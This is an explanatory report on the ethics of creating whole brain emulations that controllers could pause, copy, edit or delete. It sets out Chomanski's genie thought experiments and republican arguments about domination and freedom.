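# Is it wrong to create a whole brain emulation that its controllers could exploit?

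## What is a whole brain emulation, and why would it be at its operator's mercy?

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, and perhaps to feel what it would feel. Making one is popularly called mind uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If somebody does, the emulation will exist as data on hardware run by other people, who will be able to change, copy, pause or delete it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Chomanski (2022) asked whether it is acceptable to create a mind so exposed to others, and concluded that the answer depends on what those others will do.

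In this report, the creator is the person or organisation that decides to make an emulation. A controller is anyone who can alter, copy, pause or delete it once it is running, who might be the creator, a hosting company, a later buyer or a thief.

### Scanning, modelling, running

According to *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025), the most foreseeable route to an emulation begins with microscopy. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. This destroys the brain. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Neuroscientists think that memories lie in the pattern of synapses, so a tracing program that misses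 some synapses could leave the emulated person with amnesia.

But a map is static, so modellers give each neuron and synapse equations that govern how strongly and how quickly it responds. They take the values for these equations from recordings of living brains where these exist, and otherwise infer them from the shape and chemistry of the cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word emulation for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes are at work in it, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory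 or report that it had none.

A computer runs the model in very small time steps. At each step it calculates the new state of every neuron from the previous state, takes in signals from a simulated or robotic body, and sends commands back to that body. Between steps, the whole mind, including its memories and mood, is a set of stored numbers, which makes possible most of what a controller can do to an emulation.

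### Where the science stands in late 2026

Researchers have got as far as insects. In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues described, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a network of 172,433 neurons built from the mapped brain and nerve cord of one adult fruit fly. They did not train the network, and they took the neurons' settings unchanged from an earlier model. They connected it to a simulated body and let this virtual fly walk through arenas with walls and sources of odour. The fly reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%. The measured wiring therefore accounts for much of the behaviour.

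The wiring diagram does not capture everything. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known, and only seven met every criterion the team had set in advance. Some of the others needed things that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as electrical connections between cells and the constant background activity of a living brain. In one part of the simulated brain that handles smell, an odour set off 68% of the cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to get near the real figure. A company called Eon Systems also showed its own fly-brain model moving a virtual body in March 2026, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that the company hopes to go on to a mouse and eventually a human.

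A human brain is much harder to emulate than a fly's. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it. No one has recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, which would help modellers set and test the parameters of their models. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Researchers have already run networks of tens of billions of artificial neurons (Bradley and Saad, 2025, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*), though these were not based on a measured human connectome.

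Forecasts therefore put human emulations decades away. Bradley and Saad allow that detailed ones may never be feasible, but say that AI systems which automate research could bring them sooner than current progress suggests. Forecasts can change quickly, as estimates for brain mapping show. In 2023, one estimate for mapping a mouse brain put the human checking alone at $7 billion to $21 billion and the whole project at up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that new staining methods and an AI tool for checking traced neurons could reduce this to about $100 million and five years, and predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

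### Two assumptions

Exposing an emulation to other people's power can be wrong only if there is somebody to wrong. So the discussion assumes that the emulation is conscious and has the same moral status as the person whose brain it was modeled on.

In *Everything and more*, Mandelbaum (2022) doubts the first of these, because he favours a biological theory on which consciousness may depend on how living neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. If he is right, copying the wiring would not be enough. An emulation would have to reproduce the brain in far finer detail than its advocates suppose, and even then it might not be conscious. Chomanski does not try to settle the dispute, but he thinks the chance of success is high enough for the consequences to deserve serious thought.

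Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) give a fairly simple argument for equal moral status in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They hold that if one being deserves less consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain it, and that only psychological and social differences are relevant. What a mind runs on matters only if it affects how that mind thinks, feels and relates to others. They also imagine surgeons who replace a woman's brain piece by piece with artificial parts that make the same contribution to her psychology. No single replacement seems to take away any of her rights, so she ends up wholly artificial with her rights intact. The argument assumes that consciousness survives each replacement, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. For those who accept it, an emulation of an adult has the same moral claims as any other adult. Anders Sandberg,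 who began the ethical study of emulation, said in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that even people who doubt that emulations feel anything had better assume they do.

### What a controller can do

In a passage from *Ethics of brain emulations* that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg (2014) describes the basic ways an emulation is vulnerable. Anyone with access to the computer can erase or change the data that make up the emulation, including its mental states. Its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and someone could copy it without its knowledge.

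Erasing the data and all the backups kills the emulation. If a backup remains, erasing the data causes what Sandberg described to Live Science as a partial death, in which the restored emulation loses only what has happened since the backup. Schwitzgebel and Garza likewise suggest that if a being splits into five near-identical copies and one of them dies ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being with no copies. But whoever holds the backup decides whether to restore the emulation.

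To pause an emulation, a controller only has to stop computing the next step. The emulation would notice no gap. It could resume a second or fifty years later, and could tell which from the date if the controller let it see the date. The controller can also adjust the emulation's speed. In a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asked whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time, so that it could deal normally with people outside.

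Because copying leaves the original person untouched, they could go about their day while the copy worked, or answered questions under pressure, on a machine in another country. Reading someone's diary in secret wrongs them even if they never find out. Secret copying seems at least as bad, because on the assumptions above the copy is a second person with interests of its own.

A controller can also return an emulation to an earlier saved state, erasing everything it has learned since then, including anything about the controller. A controller who wanted it to agree to a bad bargain could make the offer, note its objections, restore the earlier state and try again with better answers. Unlike a human, the emulation would not remember having refused.

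A controller might also edit an emulation's mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine the manager of a simulated world adjusting the psychological settings of the minds inside it, and they note that a maker might be able to choose how happy such a mind is by default. It is unclear how precisely anyone could do this to an emulation. A controller can copy or delete a file without understanding it, but removing one loyalty or implanting one desire would take knowledge of the brain that nobody has. Crude interference would be easier, though it might also be crueller to the emulation.

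The controller also controls the emulation's surroundings. Everything the emulation sees, hears and touches reaches it as input, and if it lives in a virtual world, the controller can change that world at will, even causing disasters and miracles. Schwitzgebel and Garza call these "godlike powers" and conclude that whoever holds them has the obligations of a god, including a duty to prevent needless suffering.

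Even a well-meaning controller might use these powers. Bradley and Saad describe an imaginary emulation, Emma, whose makers sincerely want to solve humanity's problems. The makers confine her, watch her and modify her goals to make her safe.

### Vulnerability and its degrees

Chomanski calls beings in this position extremely vulnerable, drawing on an account of vulnerability from political philosophy. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. Villagers who live beside a volcano are at risk whatever anyone else does, which he calls absolute vulnerability. The other kind depends on what other people choose to do. He gives the example of someone stuck in a deep pit where mudslides are common. While nobody can help, that person's vulnerability is like the villagers'. Once someone higher up has a rope and could easily throw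 it, the person in the pit is vulnerable to the rope holder, because the danger now depends on the rope holder's willingness to help.

According to Vrousalis, B is vulnerable to A in this relational sense if B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. He presents these conditions as jointly sufficient, so there may be other ways to be vulnerable. Chomanski restates them as a full definition, which is a stronger claim.

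Vrousalis holds that A exploits B when the two stand in a systematic relationship and A uses B's vulnerability to extract a net benefit. A need not intend to exploit B. A buyer who mistakes a hungry man for an eccentric millionaire and gets his coat for next to nothing has exploited him without knowing it. By the same reasoning, a company that believed its emulations felt nothing could still exploit them. An operator who carelessly leaves an emulation running in a broken and frightening environment wrongs it but does not exploit it, because the operator gains nothing. Abuse is the better word for the whole range of wrongs, including exploitation, which is the kind that benefits the operator.

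Chomanski treats each of the three conditions as a matter of degree, although on a strict reading a person is either vulnerable or not. A person is less vulnerable when there are more independent providers, when what they provide is less important, and when each provider has less freedom to refuse. Four cases illustrate this.

| | Who can provide | What is at stake | Freedom to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
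| An infant | Parents, and failing them relatives or the state | Survival and nearly everything else | Limited by law, custom and, usually, love |
| An airline passenger | One crew, for a few hours | Survival | Almost none, since the crew are on the same aircraft |
| An emulation on one host | One controller | Survival, senses, surroundings | Nearly complete, unless law or contract limits it |
| An emulation with five independent hosts | Five controllers | The same | Each is as free as before, but one refusal does less damage |

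The passenger and the emulation on one host both depend on a single provider to stay alive, but they differ in the last column. In practice, there would probably be few providers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory to run, several times what the largest single processor of its kind holds. A human brain would need far more, so the first human emulations would presumably run in data centres that few organisations own.

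Some invented numbers show why Chomanski insists that the providers be independent. Suppose each host has a one-in-ten chance of refusing service in a given year. An emulation with one host then has a one-in-ten chance of losing all service that year. With five independent hosts, the chance that all refuse in the same year is one in 100,000. If the five rent space from the same data centre, or answer to the same government, the risk rises back towards one in ten. Chomanski adds that a connection between providers can also help, if they are rivals and one host's refusal makes another more eager to step in. All of this assumes that the emulation can move, which it cannot do if its current host refuses to release its data.

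A larger difficulty is that the definition is about withholding goods, as the person with the rope does, but a controller can also change an emulation directly, for example by rewriting a memory. One could stretch the definition by counting being left alone as a good that the controller provides by doing nothing. But an emulation needs electricity from only one willing host, whereas being left alone requires restraint from every party with access. If five hosts each hold a copy, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of tampering with it, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%. More hosts therefore make an emulation safer from being switched off but less safe from being altered or copied. Chomanski's three scales measure the first danger well but barely capture the second, although the powers he quotes from Sandberg are mostly of the second kind.

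### Why lifelong dependence is worse for an adult

Very young children are the closest human comparison. They too depend on others for their survival and their surroundings, and they did not consent to this. Chomanski notes that philosophers of childhood disagree about whether this condition is good or bad for children. He thinks it much less controversial that the same condition, prolonged indefinitely, would be bad for an adult, other things being equal.

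He offers little argument for this, but one is easy to supply. An infant depends on others because it cannot yet feed itself or judge what is good for it, and this dependence shrinks as its abilities grow. An emulation of an adult has an adult's abilities from the start. It can make plans and commitments and form its own view of how to live, but it can carry out its plans only for as long as a controller allows. Its dependence does not compensate for any lack of judgement, and the emulation has no prospect of outgrowing it.

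Adults do make themselves vulnerable, and their lives are often better for it. Friends and lovers can hurt each other badly, but Vrousalis accepts that some vulnerability is part of what makes love and affection valuable, and would not want to be rid of it. Chomanski sees two differences between friendship and an emulation's dependence on its controller. People generally don't need their friends to stay alive, and they choose their friends. Airline passengers do trust the crew with their lives, but they chose to fly and can leave the aircraft within a day. An emulation had no say in becoming dependent, because it did not exist beforehand, and its dependence may never end. Vrousalis's remark about love suggests a further difference. The vulnerabilities he has in mind tend to be mutual over the course of a life, whereas an emulation usually has no comparable power over its controller.

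Of these differences, the lack of consent matters less than it first appears, since infants don't consent either and few people conclude that having children is wrong. The length of the dependence and the mismatch between an adult's mind and an infant's position matter more. These differences don't settle whether such dependence is bad in itself, as philosophers who object to unchecked power even when its holder is kind would say, or bad because of what the controller may one day do.

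### An older worry about suffering

Earlier philosophical opposition to making conscious machines mostly rested on a different worry, that researchers will create suffering by accident, perhaps on an enormous scale. Chomanski attributes this fear to Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers. An engineering error might put a mind in constant distress, and the researchers might never notice, because nobody can reliably tell when an artificial system becomes conscious or what it feels. Metzinger wants a ban on such research, while Basl proposes milder precautions. In a passage that io9 quotes, Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered with mental defects, who would feel those defects and have no representative on any ethics committee.

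This worry applies to emulations too. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would then have a duty to look after. But this problem comes from ignorance, and better knowledge might solve it. Researchers might learn to measure an emulation's pain, and they could give it virtual painkillers, as Sandberg suggested for virtual animals.

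Chomanski supposes for the sake of argument that no emulation suffers pointlessly or without somebody knowing. Controllers would still have all the same powers over emulations, and could use several of them without causing pain. Deleting a paused emulation causes it no pain, and secretly copying one doesn't change how it feels. Good measurements of suffering might even help a controller who meant harm, by showing how much pressure a particular mind could stand before it gave way.

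## Does the answer depend on how the controllers will behave?

Chomanski imagines a person who must decide whether to create a child who would be about as exposed to another person's power as an emulation. He then changes the character of the people in the story and asks whether the decision is still acceptable.

### The device and the genie

The story involves an imaginary device that can sit unnoticed in a person's body. Its operator can remotely alter that person's brain chemistry, and with it their personality, intelligence, moods and emotions. Pressing a button can make a cheerful person depressed or a very intelligent person less intelligent than average. Another switch kills the person at once. The device never fails and nobody can destroy it.

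In GENIE 1, a man called Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen human embryos that will probably never develop into adults. A genie offers to turn one embryo of Balthasar's choice into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant the device, which Balthasar alone will control, and then disappear without setting any conditions on how he uses his power. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo loses its chance of a human life. Everybody in this world, including Balthasar, reliably does what justice requires and never puts their own wellbeing ahead of what is right.

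Chomanski asks whether Balthasar may accept this offer. This is a question of individual morality, and a scientist deciding whether to make an emulation faces the same choice. Chomanski also asks whether the genie may make the offer. He calls this an institutional question because the genie stands for whoever sets the rules that let people acquire such power. In GENIE 1, he thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it. Balthasar will not abuse the child, so the genie does not need to vet him beforehand or watch him afterwards.

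In GENIE 2, the offer and the device are the same, but the people are different. They almost never consider anyone else's welfare, they often enjoy other people's suffering, and causing it is often their strongest motive. Here Balthasar would be wrong to accept, because he would almost certainly abuse the child, and the genie would be wrong to offer, because he could foresee this. Laws and inspections would not help, since equally cruel people would write the laws and carry out the inspections.

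Chomanski supposes that most real people are mainly self-interested, while some would fit GENIE 1 and some GENIE 2. If Balthasar were like most people, he would not go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might use the device when the child's interests conflicted with his own. He might also do harm out of ignorance even when he meant well. Chomanski finds it far less clear whether the genie may make the offer to such a man. He thinks nobody could rely on Balthasar to protect the child unless the genie first gave Balthasar selfish reasons to do so.

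### The argument in steps

Chomanski does not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. In GENIE 1, Balthasar may accept the power and the genie may offer it.
2. In GENIE 2, Balthasar may not accept it and the genie may not offer it.
3. The only relevant difference between the two cases is how people are likely to behave.
4. If an act is permissible in one case and wrong in another, a relevant difference between the cases must explain why.
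5. So whether someone may make another person extremely vulnerable depends, at least in large part, on what those with power over that person are likely to do.
6. Creating an emulation is like accepting the genie's offer in the respects that matter, and setting the rules for emulation research is like making the offer.
7. So whether someone may create an emulation, or let others create one, depends at least in large part on what people are likely to do with their power over it.

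Premise 3 is not quite true as the cases stand. In GENIE 2, nearly everyone is cruel, so a child born there would probably have a terrible life even without the device. Our verdict might reflect how awful the place is and have little to do with Balthasar's power.

A third case removes the doubt. Suppose Balthasar is cruel, everyone else is just, and nobody else will ever learn about the device. The decent people around the child would otherwise protect the child from him, but the device lets him torment the child for decades while they think the child is ill. It would plainly be wrong for him to accept the device because of what he would do with it. So the conclusion still holds, and this case supports it somewhat better than the evidence Chomanski gives.

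A change in people's conduct is enough to turn a clearly acceptable decision into a clearly wrong one, which supports the words "in large part." But other factors could have the same effect. If everyone were just but the child was certain to have a short life of untreatable pain, many people would again say that Balthasar should refuse.

### When Balthasar and the genie should decide differently

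Balthasar and the genie get the same answer in both imaginary worlds, but they might get different answers in the real one. Suppose the genie visits a thousand men and cannot tell the 990 who would treat the child well from the ten who would torture it. If he makes the offer to all of them and they all accept, he can expect ten children to be tortured, which seems a strong reason not to make it. Yet one of the 990 might do nothing wrong by accepting if he had good grounds for trusting himself. And even if the genie screened candidates well, a man who knew he had a violent streak that the screening had missed should still refuse.

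A careful laboratory's good record does not show that the law should let everyone make emulations. It may not even show that the laboratory itself would be right to make one, since people tend to overrate their own fairness, and staff and owners change over the years that an emulation might run.

It is also somewhat odd for a cruel Balthasar to turn down the offer because he predicts his own cruelty, since he could accept it and then behave well. Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own future wrongdoing as a fact to plan around or as something still up to them. Chomanski in effect takes the first view, since he holds that accepting in GENIE 2 is wrong because abuse is nearly certain. That seems right where a child is at stake, because the fact that Balthasar could have behaved better doesn't help the child.

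Chomanski gives more weight to the genie's decision than to Balthasar's. His abstract describes concerns about vulnerability as "more matters of institutional design than individual ethics". The cases do not quite establish this. Good institutions would make Balthasar's decision easier, but a scientist in a country without them still has to decide, and the argument suggests that he should often decide against creating an emulation. Chomanski also proposes what good institutions might look like.

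### Reasoning from clear cases

The method behind the genie stories is common in applied ethics. Chomanski takes his description of it from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who used the method in a 2010 article on immigration. Huemer thinks that general theories such as utilitarianism are too controversial to argue from, so he starts from a specific case that nearly everyone judges in the same way and argues that the disputed case is like it. Peter Singer's 1972 article on famine is a well-known example. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer argues that giving money to save distant strangers is no different in any way that matters.

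The method lets people who disagree about theory reason together. It works less well here than in Singer's article, because intuitions are unclear about the real world, which is the case Chomanski most needs to judge. Suppose we score societies from 0 to 1 by how reliably their members treat vulnerable people justly, with GENIE 2 at 0 and GENIE 1 at 1. From the stories, we learn that creating an emulation is wrong at 0 and permissible at 1. Chomanski adds that it becomes more justified as a society moves towards 1. All of this is compatible with its becoming permissible at 0.6 or only at 0.999. We need some other argument to determine how much risk of abuse is acceptable.

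The perfect people in GENIE 1 create a different problem. Readers are used to people who sometimes misuse power, so they may feel uneasy about Balthasar's device even after being told that he will never misuse it. We can't tell from the story whether their unease shows that the power is wrong in itself or that they haven't fully absorbed the assumption that he won't misuse it.

Intuitions can also change when someone adds a detail that a story left out. In *The specter of corporate necromancy*, Zohny (2025) criticised thought experiments about "digital doppelgängers", AI systems trained to imitate a particular person, sometimes after that person's death. He argued that the thought experiments left out how long such a replica would remain open to exploitation, and that including this might fundamentally change people's judgements. Chomanski avoids this mistake because exposure to exploitation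 is central to his cases. But the genie stories leave out other things about emulations, and premise 6 holds only if those things make no difference.

### How an emulation differs from the child

#### The embryo already exists

If Balthasar refuses, a frozen embryo goes without a life. A scientist who decides against making an emulation leaves no one in that position. GENIE 1 may therefore appeal to readers partly because it looks like a rescue, at least if they think an embryo already has a claim to life. This weakens the argument, because the permission that Chomanski finds in GENIE 1 may not fully extend to emulations.

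One way to check is to suppose that the genie makes a child out of nothing. In a world of perfectly just people, most readers would probably still let Balthasar say yes. In a riskier world, he would have one less reason to take the chance. The difference therefore doesn't change the two extreme verdicts, but it makes a position between them harder to defend. The difference would disappear if emulation preserved personal identity, so that the scanned person woke up as the emulation. Chomanski mentions this possibility in a footnote and says that such people could arrange for their own protection before the scan.

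#### The genie could have left the device out

A genie who can grow a child by magic could presumably do so without implanting a device. Even in GENIE 1, a reader might fairly ask why he insists on the device, and might think less of the offer because of it. An emulation is exposed to control because it runs on a computer that other people can reach, not because its maker adds a means of control. This makes the creator easier to defend than the genie, at least until engineers find a way to make emulations that nobody else can tamper with. A creator who could use such a method and did not would be in much the same position as the genie.

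#### An emulation has a formed character from the start

Chomanski (2023) tests a different set of analogies in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* In one, a professor steers a gifted student into an academic career by not mentioning other careers that would suit her just as well. In another, he gets the same result by slipping a mind-control pill into her water. Chomanski thinks the pill is worse because it overrides capacities she developed independently of the professor. Programming a new artificial person to want to serve is not like giving someone the pill, he argues, because there are no capacities or values to override beforehand.

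That defence does not cover editing an emulation of an adult. The emulation begins with values, loyalties and habits that the original person took decades to form, so changing them without its agreement is very much like the pill. It is bad that Balthasar could shape the child before it had a settled character, but by Chomanski's reasoning it is worse for a controller to override a character that has already developed. The case against creating emulations is therefore stronger wherever such editing is likely.

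#### Balthasar cannot lose control of the device

Nobody can steal or duplicate Balthasar's device, but a thief could steal and copy an emulation. This difference doesn't matter in GENIE 1, where any thief would be as just as Balthasar, and it matters little in GENIE 2, where a thief would be as cruel as he is. It matters a great deal in a world with both just and cruel people. If Balthasar were the only just person in GENIE 2, the child would at least be safe from the device. An emulation whose controller was the only just person there would be safe only until somebody broke into the computer. The thief could then make a thousand copies, each of them a new victim.

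Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, linked the dangers of emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time from theft, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if they could not. They were writing about danger to human societies, but an emulation's own safety depends on the same contest. They also concluded that publishing emulation methods would make the technology safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous otherwise.

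This is consistent with Chomanski's conclusion, which already refers to what "others" will do. Those others include buyers, hackers, governments and whoever inherits the company, so checking the original creator's character, as the genie might check Balthasar's, covers only a small part of the risk.

#### The child has a body and neighbours

Balthasar's device acts on the child's brain but does not control what the child sees or whom the child meets. The child can make friends and learn from them how other people live. The child also benefits from attachments that an emulation may lack. Chomanski points out that children tend to have a special bond with their parents and a special status in society. He doubts that emulations would have similar bonds with their creators. Without such bonds, the creators would have less reason of their own not to exploit them.

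Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people would probably owe human-grade artificial minds more than they owe human strangers. If so, a creator has a parent's duties but may lack a parent's feelings, which makes abuse more likely than in the genie story and so also strengthens the case against creating an emulation.

However, Balthasar's device changes a personality exactly as he wishes, and real controllers might be limited to cruder interference for some time.

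#### The creator may want something in return

Balthasar gains nothing from the child's existence except the power itself, but a company that makes an emulation will probably want it to do work. Bradley and Saad note that emulations would cost far more to develop than to run, so their creators could profit by selling their services on a large scale. Because emulations would be easy to copy, they could also become a source of cheap labour. A controller who pays for computing time by the hour and sells the results has a reason to speed up the work, cut rest periods and delete copies that have finished their tasks.

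Wanting somebody's labour is not wrong in itself, and a just controller could offer fair terms and accept a refusal. But in the real world as Chomanski describes it, most people are mainly self-interested, and profit gives them a steady reason to use powers that an ordinary Balthasar might leave alone for years. Because profit would affect their conduct, Chomanski's argument becomes more relevant here, and the outlook for the emulation becomes worse.

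#### An emulation might be dangerous

A child with a device in its body threatens nobody, so a just Balthasar would never need to use the device to protect other people. Bradley and Saad think that controllers of powerful artificial minds, unlike Balthasar, would often face a conflict between protecting people and treating the minds ethically. Making such minds safe for humanity could easily involve deceiving them, making them suffer or wrongfully destroying them. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating these minds, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems.

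So well-meaning controllers, like the makers of the imaginary Emma, might do terrible things to an emulation for the sake of other people to whom they also have obligations. This conflict need not arise in a world like GENIE 1, where an emulation copied from a perfectly just person would presumably also be just. In the real world it can arise, so reliable goodwill is not enough to make an emulation safe.

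### Replies and neighbouring work

No philosopher seems to have published a reply to Chomanski's argument in the four years since it appeared. Bradley and Saad do not cite it in their discussion of emulations, and Ziesche does not cite it in the draft *Vulnerable digital minds* (2025), which is the closest to it in subject.

Ziesche uses "vulnerable" differently, to describe digital minds that are disadvantaged compared with others by poor data, outdated software or failing hardware, and he asks whether upgrades could cure all of them. On Chomanski's account, a brilliant emulation on perfect hardware is still extremely vulnerable if one company can switch it off, and an upgrade wouldn't help unless it also changed who had access to the emulation. Ziesche's recommendations, such as monitoring tools and better training data, therefore leave Chomanski's problem mostly unsolved.

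### Is conduct all that matters?

The genie stories make a good case that the controllers' expected conduct matters, but some of Chomanski's other work suggests that something else might matter too. In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), he argued that it is unethical to create artificial agents of human-level intelligence and program them to be obedient servants. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, similarly argues that designing AI systems to be willing servants would violate their autonomy, if those systems have moral status. On these views, a company that edits an emulation to love its job does something wrong even if everyone treats the emulation with great consideration from then on.

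A defender of the genie argument can reasonably answer that the editing was itself a misuse of power. A perfectly just Balthasar would not have done it. If conduct includes what the creator does while making the mind, conduct still explains what went wrong.

But this answer works only when someone has acted. It does not help against a critic who thinks Balthasar's power over the child wrongs it even if he never uses the device. Such a critic rejects the first premise. The child in GENIE 1 may be safe and happy all its life, but it is safe because its master happens to be kind.

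## Is the power itself wrong, even if nobody abuses it?

Philosophers in the republican tradition would call Balthasar's child unfree even in GENIE 1, where everyone is perfectly just. The tradition, which is unrelated to the American political party, goes back to Rome. Its main idea is that free people have no master, whereas liberals usually hold that people are free when nobody obstructs them. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Today's republicans and their critics write about slaves, wives and citizens, not emulations, so applying their arguments to Balthasar or to a company that hosts an emulation is an inference.

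### The kindly master

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) holds that a person is free to do something or not do it to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in the choice. Anyone who has that ability dominates the person, even if they never use it. Interference includes physically stopping, punishing or threatening someone, and deceiving them about their options.

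An ability to interfere is uncontrolled when nothing would protect the person if the powerful party had a change of heart. Some republicans insist that the person herself must exercise control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by allies who take her side or by suitable laws. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, repeats Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by making him wait, but does not dominate him, because the interference is on his terms. A friend who kept the key for the man's own good, without his agreement, would dominate him.

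Lovett and Pettit's main examples are slavery in the American South and marriage in the nineteenth century. The wife of a kindly husband could do much as she liked, but only while he stayed well disposed, so in effect she acted with his permission. She was better off than a cruel man's wife, but her husband still dominated her. As a rough test of whether someone has enough protection, Lovett and Pettit ask whether she could look the other party in the eye without his power to interfere giving her any reason for fear or deference.

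### Applying the definition

Balthasar's device lets him interfere with the child, and any interference would be voluntary. Only his own sense of justice protects the child. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit refuses to count even a firm moral conviction as a control, because the person who holds it might still interfere out of weakness or malice. So Balthasar dominates the child throughout its life, even though that life is happy.

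The device also lets Balthasar remove the child's wish to leave. Slave owners could stop a slave from leaving, but they never had this power. Republicans want a person to be protected whatever that person prefers, and this protection means little if somebody else can choose the preference.

A hosting company can likewise interfere with an emulation by pausing it, editing it or feeding it false information. The definition covers organised groups as well as individuals, so both the company and a single employee with the right password can dominate the emulation. Power cuts and careless mistakes do not count as interference, because nobody chooses them. Whether the company's power is uncontrolled may differ from one company to the next. If the company pauses the emulation every night on the emulation's own standing instruction, and the emulation could cancel that instruction and enforce the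 cancellation, the company is like the friend with the key. It is like the kindly husband if it merely has a policy of doing what its emulations ask and could drop that policy at any time.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes domination as an ill that matters only when its victims are natural persons, as opposed to groups such as companies and states. An emulation is not a group, and if it has the moral status of the person whose brain it copies, it is hard to see why dominating it would not matter.

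Slave owners needed a great deal of help from courts, neighbours and the northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, includes such support in her definition of domination as subjection to another's "robustly empowered" will. That power usually comes from law and custom. She leaves aside fantastical people who could subdue others unaided. Balthasar is one of these, and emulation might produce real ones. A thief with a stolen copy and a powerful enough computer would not need courts or neighbours to take his side, as long as nobody found out.

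### Does it matter how likely interference is?

Many liberals reply that only the likelihood of interference affects freedom. Robert Goodin, Frank Jackson, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended versions of this view. Kramer imagines a giant who is clever and strong enough to rule the village where she was born. She hates the thought of interfering with anyone and goes to live alone in distant hills, so the chance that she will use her power is effectively zero. Kramer thinks it implausible that her existence makes the villagers unfree.

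Carter and Kramer can still explain why most slaves of kind masters are less free than other people. As Boccacci (2023) explains in *Domination and Freedom*, they count the combinations of actions open to a person and weight future ones by the probability that nobody will interfere. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. Similarly, an emulation might be free to criticise its host or to keep running at full speed, but not to do both. If there were, say, a 5% chance that the host would slow it down for complaining, the combination would count for 95% of its full weight.

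In GENIE 1, the chance that Balthasar will abuse the device is zero, and he would not punish the child for anything it said. So on the liberal view, the device does not take away any of the child's freedom, and Chomanski's verdict holds.

Pettit answered Goodin and Jackson in "Freedom and Probability" (2008). One of his objections is that if freedom depended only on how likely interference is, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. An emulation would likewise become slightly freer each time it praised its host. This seems absurd, although Kramer can reply that a slave who has to flatter his master has already lost the freedom to be rude without risk. But neither side can use the example against GENIE 1, because a perfectly just Balthasar would treat a rude child exactly as well as a polite one.

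Pettit also holds that mere possibility is enough only when somebody already has the power to interfere, as Bryan (2021) explains in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*. When somebody might acquire that power, the probability counts instead. On this view, an emulation's current host dominates it, however trustworthy the host is. A stranger who might one day break into the host's computers matters only in proportion to how likely that is. The distinction is useful for emulations because several people may already have access, and many more could get it.

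It still has consequences that critics find hard to accept. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of the general, who never meant to fire them. Gaus finds it counterintuitive to say that he became freer when the general finally gave up the missiles. Bryan says so anyway, and treats the case as a sign that safeguards were missing, because somebody should have been tracking the missiles. A retired administrator whose old password still opens a running emulation holds the same kind of power on a smaller scale. Even a reader who agrees with Gaus about freedom would want the company to cancel the password.

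Boccacci offers a compromise. He accepts the liberal measure of how much freedom people have but thinks that domination lowers the value of that freedom. He considers a slave who has few duties, generous resources and no working skills, and who would be destitute if freed. Measured by her options, she may have more freedom as a slave, but something is plainly wrong with that freedom. An emulation might be in her position if it runs on a rich and indulgent host and could otherwise afford only an hour of computing a day. On this view, the child in GENIE 1 could lack something, but the benefits of living might outweigh that lack.

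### Can anyone be free of domination?

Simpson argues against the republican view from its own premises. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could alone. The slave does as he likes, but only because the masters jointly permit it, and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson argues that if the slave of one kind master is unfree, this slave is too.

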